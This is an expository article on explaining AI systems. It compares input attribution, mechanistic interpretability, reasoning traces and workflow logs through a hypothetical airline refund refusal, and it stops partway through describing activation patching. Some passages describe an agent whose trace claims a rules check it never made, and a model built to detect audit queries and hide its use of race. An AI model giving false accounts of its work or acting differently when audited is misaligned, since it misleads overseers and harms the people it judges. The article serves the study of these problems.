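# Process-level and mechanistic explanations of AI systems: reasoning traces, workflow records and feature attribution

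## What the two kinds of explanation explain

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to explain why an AI system gave one output and not another, and how it got there. These explanations are needed because developers choose a system's architecture and training data, but an automatic procedure sets its billions of numerical parameters, and the result often works without anyone knowing how. Researchers have developed two broad kinds of explanation. A process-level explanation describes the steps a system went through, based on the reasoning it wrote or a log of its actions. (Legal guidance uses "process-based" differently, to mean an account of how an organisation designed and governed its system.) A model-level explanation is based on calculations or experiments on the model itself.

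### From tokens to trajectories

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which can be whole words, punctuation marks, or fragments with no meaning of their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model maps each number to a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes potential meanings of the token, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In these layers, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier text. For example, the vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run through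 the layers, from input tokens to probabilities, is a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations.

Each forward pass yields probabilities for the next token. Software around the model uses them to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes. Everything the model has written so far becomes input to whatever it writes next. This matters a good deal for reasoning models, which developers train further to write about a problem before answering it. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, improves performance on various tasks that involve logic. Keller and Eisenmann describe it as "intended to model" verbalised reasoning, which states a purpose but leaves open whether the text matches the computation.

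*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. It describes building an agent by combining a language model with a harness, which is ordinary computer code that constructs the prompts, calls outside tools such as a database or a browser, and keeps track of state. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness also supplies its memory by storing what has happened and putting the relevant part back into the prompt.

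Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write the difference down formally. A static predictor is a fixed mapping y = f(x), and an explanation of it concerns one input x and one output y. An agent's run is a trajectory:

τ = (s0, a0, o0, s1, a1, o1, …, sT)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes (such as a tool call), o_t is the observation that comes back, and T is the final step. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory. An agent can misread one tool result, make a series of sensible choices based on that misreading, and still fail at the task.

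### One refusal, four explanations

In a hypothetical case, a passenger writes to an airline's AI customer-service agent that her flight did not take off and she wants a refund. Under the airline's rules, basic economy passengers get no refund if they cancel, but everyone gets one if the airline cancels. The agent has two tools, one that fetches a booking and one that searches the rules. It fetches the booking, which contains the entries "fare: basic economy" and "cancelled by: carrier", and then refuses the refund.

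In the notation above, s0 holds the passenger's message and the agent's instructions, a0 is the call to the booking tool, o0 is the booking, s1 is the state with the booking added, and a1 is the refusal. The airline asks four people to find out what went wrong.

The first scores the parts of the input and finds that "Basic economy" scores high and "cancelled by: carrier" scores close to zero. The second studies the activations and finds a group of internal components that responds to non-refundable fares and raises the probability of refusal wording, whatever the cancellation entry contains. When she switches the group off, the model drafts an approval. The third reads the reasoning trace: "I have checked the rules. Basic economy tickets are non-refundable, so I must decline." The fourth opens the workflow record and finds one call to the booking tool, its result, and the refusal eight seconds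 later, with no search of the rules.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Access it needs | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (input scores) | Which parts of the input influenced the output, and how much? | Inputs and outputs for some methods; gradients or activations for others | The analyst, by measuring the model |
| Mechanistic explanation | Through which internal parts and interactions did the input lead to the output? | Parameters and activations, with the power to change them | The analyst, by experimenting on the model |
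| Reasoning trace | Which reasons and steps did the model write down? | The text generated before the answer | The model |
| Workflow record | What did the agent do, in what order, and what came back? | The harness's logs | The software around the model |

Based on the workflow record, the airline could make an easy repair by having the harness search the rules before any refusal. The mechanistic finding is a reason to doubt that this will be enough, because the components push towards refusal regardless of who cancelled and may continue to do so even when the model has the right rule.

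Most writing on the subject divides explanations into two groups, rather than the four rows in this table. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, report calls for a shift from feature-level explanation to "system-level interpretability", which covers trajectories, reasoning and tool use together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the model, which only returns probabilities for the next token, from the system, the software that turns those probabilities into something useful. They count reading a chain of thought as system-level explanation. The two-way distinction is real but too coarse, because it groups together explanations that differ in the respects that determine how far to trust them.

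Kästner and Crook give a model-level example in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as a phone when a paper label with the word "phone" was stuck on it. An attribution method could correctly identify the label as the input that mattered, but it would not show how the model used the label or why it ignored the fruit. Researchers found the explanation inside the network, in neurons that respond both to a thing and to its written name.

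An agent writes its own reasoning traces, while the system it runs in records the interaction logs. Chaduvula and colleagues group the two in one family of methods but warn that traces are "self-reported" and can diverge from what actually drove the behaviour. They propose linking each stated intention to the matching tool call and result, and flagging any gap between what the agent "said" and what it has "done". The invented refusal has such a gap, since the trace mentions a check of the rules that never took place.

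Vineis and colleagues build the distinction into their data by storing what the agent emits (tool inputs, reflections) separately from what the environment returns (tool outputs, errors). For each requirement of the task, their method then records whether the agent behaves as if the requirement were settled, whether the agent's own text supports treating it as settled, and whether anything from the environment does. For the requirement "establish that the rules forbid a refund", the method would probably record that the airline agent treated the matter as settled, with support from its own text but none from the environment. The method labels this combination "self grounded" and classes it as agreement between behaviour and evidence, so anyone auditing the refusal would have to check the evidence from the environment separately.

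A workflow record also contains the model's own words, because the model writes the arguments of every tool call and a harness may log the reasoning trace. Such an entry establishes that the model produced the text at a certain time, but not that the text is true.

### Marr's three levels and Zednik's four questions

Cognitive scientists faced a similar confusion about what counts as explaining a mind. In 1982 the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed that fully understanding any information-processing system requires three levels of analysis. One of his examples was a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds, and addition is appropriate partly because the order in which goods reach the till should not change the bill. The algorithmic level covers how it adds, for instance by working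 through decimal digits from right to left and carrying when a column exceeds nine. The implementational level covers the gears or circuits that do this. The same algorithm can run on very different hardware, and a person can understand one level thoroughly while knowing little about the others.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, turned this scheme into a standard for explainable AI. He starts from the idea that a system is opaque only to people who lack the knowledge needed to explain its behaviour. Because different people lack different knowledge, he derives four questions from Marr's levels and asks who needs each one answered, using the example of a system that rates the risk of bank loans.

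Explaining *what* the system does means giving the function f from its input states to its output states, and the clerk who types in incomes and birth dates needs little more. Explaining *why* it does that means comparing f with some regularity f′ in the outside world. The employee who decides on the loan has to know that an output of 0.794 means considerable financial risk, a regulator has to know whether the system treats a foreign birthplace as a danger sign, and the applicant wants to know which facts about her counted. Explaining *how* the system does it means describing the intermediate states between input and output, which may be learned categories that roughly match "persevering" or "foolhardy". The engineer who must repair the system needs this description. Explaining *where* it happens means identifying the physical components involved. This mostly concerns engineers, though an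 applicant may care which country's servers hold her data.

Several of these people get what they need by "looking out" at the environment, as Zednik puts it, without having to look inside the system.

He then sorts existing techniques by question. Heatmaps, which mark the pixels most responsible for a classification, answer what-questions. They also answer why-questions when the marked pixels form a recognisable shape. If they form a handwritten 2, for example, the network output "2" because the image shows a 2. In a well-known and probably apocryphal story, a network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks by the weather, because the friendly ones had all been photographed in sunshine. A heatmap would have marked the sky as the basis for the classification.

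How-questions need other tools. Zednik gives the example of a study in which Hupkes and colleagues asked how small networks evaluate nested sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). One strategy is to work out each bracket as it closes; the other is to keep a running total, flipping signs as the brackets require. Both give −1, but just after the network reads the 3, the intermediate value should be −1 under the bracket-by-bracket strategy and 6 under the running-total strategy. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read the intermediate value from the first network's activations, and the readings fitted the running total better. Zednik points out, though, that it is unclear how anyone could use such readings to change what the network does.

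### Parts, interactions, organisation

That last complaint bears on what counts as a mechanism, because many philosophers of science treat the power to intervene as central to the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports a widely accepted minimal definition: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for it. The organisation is important because the parts of a clock, for example, keep time only when they are assembled.

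Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, rely on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation to establish whether a part of a system is responsible for an output. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Researchers can apply this test to a neural network by altering particular activations and checking whether the output changes. This standard is stricter than showing that the network contains some information. Millière and Buckner compare finding information in a network to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. A sophisticated enough instrument might recover the word, but that would not show that the pond uses it for anything.

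They also warn against what they call the Re-description Fallacy. "It only multiplies matrices" and "it only predicts the next token" are both true of a language model. But neither statement identifies the parts that matter for a given behaviour or how those parts fit together, so neither can settle an argument about what the model can do.

Kästner and Crook recount one of the clearer examples of mechanistic explanation, produced by a group of researchers around Chris Olah. The group found neurons that respond to curves in an image classifier called InceptionV1, and traced their connections back towards the input. Simple edge filters feed into detectors of short lines, which feed into detectors of longer lines and early curves, which in turn combine into curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters across five layers. To test their account, the researchers set the weights of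 an artificial curve detector by hand, following the same plan, and it responded to test images much as the original did. They had identified the circuit's parts, interactions and organisation well enough to rebuild the detector. However, the circuit covers only curves, in the early layers of one image model, and a refund decision would presumably involve a great deal more.

### Where the four explanations fall

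Feature attribution belongs to Marr's computational level. It describes the function f in finer detail and may show which feature of the world f tracks. The high score for "basic economy" answers a what-question. Mechanistic explanation answers how-questions, so it should belong to the algorithmic level, which is where Ayonrinde and Jaburi place it. They take the implementation of a neural network to be matrix multiplication and the chips that perform it, which people already understand almost completely.

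Others disagree. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places circuits and interventions on activations at the implementation level, as the counterpart of neuroscience, and reserves the algorithmic level for what researchers can infer from behaviour, such as patterns of error. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) also places the strength of mechanistic work at the implementation level, and has it meet the study of prompts at the algorithmic level. Papers also differ on where matrix multiplication belongs. Keller and Eisenmann treat it as the algorithm and the logic gates underneath as the substrate. These classifications differ because a circuit is hardware if artificial neurons are the counterpart of the brain, but a program if the computer chip is. The choice doesn't change the experiments, which suggests that the label matters less than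 the question an experiment answers.

The level of a workflow record depends on where one draws the edge of the system. The returned booking (o0) and the updated state (s1) are intermediate states of the whole airline agent, the kind needed to answer a how-question, but they are inputs and outputs of the language model alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difference another way. An etiological explanation gives the chain of earlier events that led to the thing being explained, while a constitutive explanation gives the parts that underlie it. A circuit is of the constitutive kind. A workflow record only supplies material for the etiological kind, because it shows the order of events but not which of them made a difference. To learn whether the missing rules search caused the refusal, someone has to rerun the case with the search included.

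The reasoning trace is the hardest to classify. Like an algorithmic-level account, it gives a series of steps leading to a conclusion, but the model wrote those steps itself, and they are not based on any measurement. The trace is also part of the process, since each of its tokens becomes input to the model. It can therefore influence the answer without correctly describing how the model reached it.

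### Four words for judging an explanation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If the fare type did drive the airline agent's refusal, the trace is faithful on that point. The trace is plausible even if the model refused for some other reason, because "basic economy tickets are non-refundable" sounds like a rule an airline would have. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility also does not depend on whether the model was right.

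Mistaking one for the other is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give her. Asking people to rate an explanation does not show whether it is faithful, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not show this either. Suppose a tool highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly make better decisions with this tool, even though its highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

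Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. In the nested sum example, an explanation that has the network closing one bracket after another would match its output of −1 but not its intermediate steps.

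The remaining two terms are completeness and causal relevance. An explanation is complete if it mentions every factor that mattered. If the passenger's file also contained the note "frequent complaints", and the note too had made a refusal more likely, a trace that cites only the fare would be true but incomplete. A stated factor or step is causally relevant if changing it would change the output. If the agent grants the refund when it is run again with "basic economy" replaced by "flexible" in the booking, the fare type was causally relevant. If the model still refuses when "I have checked the rules" is deleted from the trace and it continues from there, that sentence made no difference to the decision. Some authors, including Barez and colleagues, treat both properties as part of faithfulness itself, so researchers can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether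 a trace is faithful.

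## How feature attribution scores the inputs, and where the scores fail

The airline's first analyst found that "basic economy" scored high and "cancelled by: carrier" scored close to zero. Such scores come from a comparison, because an input has an effect only relative to what the model would have output without it. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, the three best-known methods, each make the comparison differently.

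### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among players who contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP on his solution. The players become the features of an input, and the proceeds become the model's output. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present, and n the number of features. The score of feature i is

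φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The first is a weight, chosen so that φ_i is the average of what i adds over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

Suppose A is the entry "basic economy", B is the note "frequent complaints", and the output is the probability that the agent refuses the refund. The probability is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with A only, 0.3 with B only and 0.9 with both.

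| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The scores sum to 0.7, the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9, but they don't show how much of it comes from the interaction between the features. Alone, A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.1, which would bring the probability to only 0.6. The other 0.3 appears when both features are present, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them. A different model with outputs of 0.2, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.9, in which the features do not interact, would get the same scores. B's score of 0.25 also doesn't predict the effect of deleting the complaints note, which would lower the probability of refusal by 0.4.

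The case for this formula is that nothing else meets a short list of demands. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) gives the usual four. Under efficiency, the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. Under symmetry, two features that always contribute equally get equal scores. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the output, and linearity requires that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list, which includes consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. (They call efficiency "local accuracy", and other authors call it "completeness". It does not guarantee that an explanation mentions every factor that mattered.)

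Computing the formula exactly means running the model on every subset of features, which for 20 features is over a million runs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples subsets instead and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. A subset of size |S| gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset of one gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five, because one feature's effect is easiest to see when almost everything else is absent or almost everything else is present.

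SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features. Few models accept an input with gaps, so the analyst has to fill in the absent features. Choosing their values without regard to the known features is easy, but it produces impossible bookings, such as a basic economy fare with a lie-flat seat. Choosing values that fit the known features avoids this. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) cites a 2020 comparison in which the two methods gave different attributions for the same model and input.

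### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour around a single input. The analyst first cuts the input into recognisable pieces, such as words or patches of an image. She then makes many copies with random pieces switched off, by deleting words or by painting over a patch with the average of its neighbours, and runs the model on each copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more. Finally she looks for the linear model g that minimises

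L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, π gives the weights of the copies, L is the weighted squared error between f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the scores.

The refund example has only four possible copies. Suppose the original gets a weight of 1, each copy with one feature missing gets a half, the copy with both missing gets a quarter, and there is no penalty. The regression then gives A 0.50 and B 0.30. These scores sum to 0.80, more than the 0.70 to be explained. But they are closer than the Shapley values to the drops from deleting one feature (0.6 for A, 0.4 for B), because copies near the original count for more.

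Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are set by rule of thumb, so its scores can violate efficiency or consistency. With the Kernel SHAP weights and no penalty, the same regression returns Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee also support SHAP with studies in which its scores matched human intuition better than those of competing methods. These studies are evidence that the scores are plausible, but they don't establish whether the scores are faithful to the model.

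### Integrated gradients

Anyone who can see inside a network can instead use the gradient, which takes less computation. It measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why the gradient isn't enough by itself. If a function equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1, its gradient at x = 2 is zero. The gradient therefore gives x no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

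Their remedy is to add up the gradients along the way. Starting from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, they move in a straight line to the real input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ] dα

F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is therefore 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough to approximate the average. For text, the path runs through the vectors that represent tokens, and most points along it don't correspond to any word.

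Two axioms motivate the method. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if they are built differently. The only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom are those that add up gradients along some path. Adding symmetry leaves only the straight-line path, unless one allows averages over several paths, such as Shapley values.

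Two attribution methods can each satisfy a reasonable set of axioms and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because raising either input alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one of these results "somewhat subjective".

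"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" turned to axioms because every experimental test the researchers could think of failed to separate errors caused by a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model, and unnatural inputs. Nobody has fully solved that problem since.

### What the baseline does to the scores

The scores depend on which file the passenger's is compared with, even when the model and the passenger stay the same. In the refund example, the comparison file contained neither feature. If the airline instead compares the passenger with a customer who also has the complaints note but a different fare, B is the same in both files and scores 0, and A scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If the comparison is with a basic economy customer who has no complaints, A scores 0 and B scores 0.4.

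The same thing happens in images. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so integrated gradients gives a black cat's fur no credit for the label "cat". Each baseline is a legitimate comparison, so these scores aren't errors, but readers can't fully interpret them unless the explanation states the baseline.

Some researchers try to avoid picking a baseline. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the actual prompt with one in which the token under study could be any token in the vocabulary. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the useful comparison is sometimes with another model. If an update makes a medical chatbot stop recommending urgent care, scores for the new version alone may show that it gives weight to "mild" and "wait", but not whether the old version did the same. They propose running the same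 attribution on both versions and explaining the difference.

### Negative results and the replies to them

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a heatmap that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it learned. They replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output downwards. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until they fitted more than 95% of the training examples, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. Maps from plain gradients passed these tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals backwards, barely changed when the upper layers were randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which has no training at all. Integrated gradients still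 showed the outline of the object, partly because its formula multiplies by the input.

Binder and colleagues objected in 2023 that this procedure leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, so strong edges continue to dominate and some resemblance is to be expected. A method that returned pure noise would score best on this test. That is a good reason not to rank methods by it, but it doesn't justify trusting a map that looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

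Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) reported a more worrying result for auditors in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built a model that predicted reoffending from real defendants' records using race alone. LIME and Kernel SHAP query a model with artificial copies of a record, and these copies differ enough from real records that a second classifier could detect them. When it did, the system switched to a harmless rule based on an irrelevant feature. LIME then reported that feature as the most important and did not reveal the role of race, although the system still judged real defendants by race. SHAP could also be fooled, though less easily.

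One response was to generate more realistic copies, which are harder to detect. Another is to change the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if the scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions and the model's training included the altered inputs those interventions create. For scores based on masking, the model must have seen masked text in training. This deals with accidental artefacts but offers little protection against a developer who wants to deceive, because an auditor would have to trust the developer's account of the training. Attention weights are not a safe alternative either. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) cites evidence that they are often unfaithful and that developers can manipulate them without affecting the predictions.

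Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into this in their work and had no principled way to resolve it. The usual defence is that the methods answer different questions, and even a small change in the question can alter the ranking. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the same tokens three times, explaining first the raw score the model gives a token (its logit), then its probability, then the logarithm of that probability. The rankings of the prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order. I expect few users of such tools know which of the three they are looking at.

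Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved the most general negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They showed that methods satisfying efficiency and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at some practical tasks, such as telling a rejected applicant what to change. Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x² both go from 0 to 1, so efficiency forces a score of 1 for each. But at x = 1 the first is rising and the second is falling, so an applicant who reads the score as advice to increase x will be wrong about the second model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then testing the model on it directly, which here means changing x a little and looking at the output.

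The axioms still have defenders. *Shapley in Context* (2026) argues that Shapley values with a fixed baseline suit language models in finance because they preserve properties that risk managers care about, and names the computation they require as a notable limitation. Nguyen responds to the theorem by testing integrated gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many internal blocks. The choice of blocks can jump abruptly along the path from baseline to input, and gradients do not capture the jumps. The sum of the scores typically differed from the true change in output by 47% of that change with 200 steps, and by 121% with 50 steps. Freezing the choice of blocks cut the gap at 200 steps to 17%. Because the scores violate efficiency, the theorem does not apply. The scores were still useful, since masking tokens in order of their scores lowered the output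 faster than masking in random order for 91% of the targets.

### When the output is a long text

All of this assumes one output. A language model's answer is a sequence of predictions, and the probability of a response y₁, …, y_T to a prompt x is a product:

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each factor has its own set of attribution scores. From the second factor on, some of the attribution can go to words the model has already written.

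In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which does help to predict an adjective, if every earlier token is scored, but it goes to "black" if only the prompt is scored. Across 120 factual questions, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to the system prompt and to formatting tokens with no content.

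Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such scores as if they showed what the prompt contributed. Suppose a model's summary of a report contains an invented fact, and the scores for that fact fall mostly on the preceding words of the summary. A misleading sentence in the report may have led the model to write those words, but an engineer looking at the scores might conclude that the report played no part and adjust how the model generates text. Ignoring the scores for generated text isn't enough to fix the problem. When Nguyen recomputed the scores with the generated words held fixed, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed.

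Reasoning models make this much worse, because they write so much before they answer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, retrieve facts scattered through a long text, sometimes with a reasoning trace and sometimes without. It answered correctly both ways. When they applied an established attribution method to the answer, the trace received around 80% of the attribution, rising above 90% as it got longer. Without a trace, 26% of the tokens known to hold the evidence ranked in the top tenth of the input by attribution, compared with fewer than 10% when there was a trace.

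The other obstacle is computing time. Pan and colleagues estimate that integrated gradients can take more than ten hours to explain one response of 5,000 tokens.

### Tracing an answer back through the reasoning

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats attribution to the supplied context and attribution to the model's reasoning trace as separate tasks. Several later methods combine them by first identifying which parts of the trace the answer depended on, and then which parts of the prompt those parts of the trace depended on.

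*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a version called CAGE. Its graph links tokens or sentences, though "attribution graph" can also mean a map of a model's internal components. CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score everything that came before each generated sentence, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each route from the prompt to the answer and adds the results for each part of the prompt. Suppose the airline agent's refusal draws 0.9 of its influence from the sentence "Basic economy tickets are non-refundable" in the trace and 0.1 from the passenger's message, and that sentence draws 0.8 from the fare entry and 0.2 from the message. The fare entry then gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the message gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. A method that counts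 only direct influence and discards the trace would give the message all the credit.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on school arithmetic problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence", so they knew which sentences were relevant. They counted how many of the relevant sentences received roughly their fair share of the attribution. CAGE did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, by 40% on average. But even on these easy problems, the best combination gave a fair share to only 64% of the relevant sentences.

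Setting negative scores to zero also discards influences that count against an output. A booking marked "cancelled by: carrier" ought to count against a refusal, but CAGE would score that influence as zero. Walker and Ewetz remove negative scores because these scores flip signs and cancel out when multiplied along many routes.

FlashTrace, a method Pan and colleagues designed for speed, treats the whole answer as one target and scores everything before it in a single pass. A second pass targets the reasoning trace, weighting each of its tokens by its score from the first pass. If the trace received 90% of the credit in the first pass, the prompt's final scores are its first-pass scores plus 0.9 times its second-pass scores. For a 5,000-token response, this took under 20 seconds, compared with 38 minutes for the fastest competing method. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying score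 measures how much of a token's information flows into the target, not its causal effect, so they check the results by deletion.

The deletion test masks the highest-scoring prompt tokens step by step and measures how quickly the probability of the original response falls. The result is the area under that probability curve, so a faster fall gives a lower, better number. On multi-step questions that combine several facts, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and the best competing method scored 0.146. On competition mathematics the margin was very small, 0.348 against 0.354.

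*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the negative scores. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with the tokens of interest masked, and measures how much the masking lowers the log-probability of the same stored response. It then works backwards through the network and splits up that difference at every operation. It uses one large step where integrated gradients needs many small ones. This step is the actual change in an operation's output between the two runs, divided by the change in its input. The final scores sum exactly to the measured difference. When two quantities that are multiplied together both change, the method splits their joint effect equally between them, much as the Shapley value split the 0.3 between the fare and the complaints note, so these scores don't show the interaction either.

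On the 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues released, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. In mathematics it scored 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace (lower is better). It also found more of the known evidence on every retrieval task, but when a question asked for eight items, its top-ranked tokens contained only 14% of that evidence.

Other work extends the idea or tests it differently. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows direct and indirect influence from images as well as text, and *Tokengeist* (2026) applies recursive tracing to agents' conversations over many turns. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) explains single predictions. Its tests use prompts with the evidence in the second part and check whether the scores are concentrated there. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) also works one token at a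 time, and outperforms older gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

### How much the tests of these methods prove

The two largest comparisons both include a task in which the model follows a chain of variable assignments, but their results differ on which method is better. In the version with two links and three parallel chains, Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace placed 70% of the evidence in the top tenth of tokens, while an older method, Information Flow Routes, placed 14% there. Liang and colleagues, also using the top tenth, report 72% for FlashTrace and 81% for Information Flow Routes, but they explained only the answer tokens and counted only tokens in the body of the passage. This change in set-up was apparently enough to reverse the ranking, which illustrates Nguyen's point about unstated questions.

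Deletion tests have a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues described in 2017. A prompt full of masking tokens is unlike anything the model normally reads, so the probability may fall because the input is strange. The test also somewhat favors DeltaTrace, which defines its scores with the same masking token. That can't fully explain DeltaTrace's result, because a simpler method in the comparison also masks text and measures the drop in probability, and it did much worse.

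More importantly, all three research groups keep the original response fixed while they delete parts of the prompt. They measure the probability the model assigns to that response and never generate a new one. In the refund case, such a test could show that removing the fare entry makes the refusal and its trace less probable, but not whether the agent would grant the refund if it started again without that entry.

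*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) does generate new text. It removes the sentences that an attribution method selected, runs the model again and checks whether the new text still implies the original. This works for models that return only text, whereas CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace were tested on open models of at most nine billion parameters. But a model can often write something similar from memory when the source sentences are gone, so a sentence that it did use may appear to make little difference.

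## How the internal computation is traced, and how it compares with the model's own account

Shapley values and gradients relate a model's output to its input. They may identify "basic economy" as the entry that led to a refusal, but they don't show how the model used it. To find out, researchers change the activations between input and output and measure the effect.

### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two runs of the same model. Suppose the airline's analyst wants to know where in the model the fare type affects the decision. She would proceed like this:

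1. She writes two prompts that differ in one detail and lead to different outputs. In the first, the booking shows a basic economy fare, and the model refuses with a probability of 0.9. In the second, it shows a premium economy fare, and the probability is 0.3.
2. She runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations from the second run.
3. She runs the first prompt again. At one layer and one token (say, layer 20 at the word "economy"), she overwrites the activation with the saved one. The later layers carry on from there as usual.
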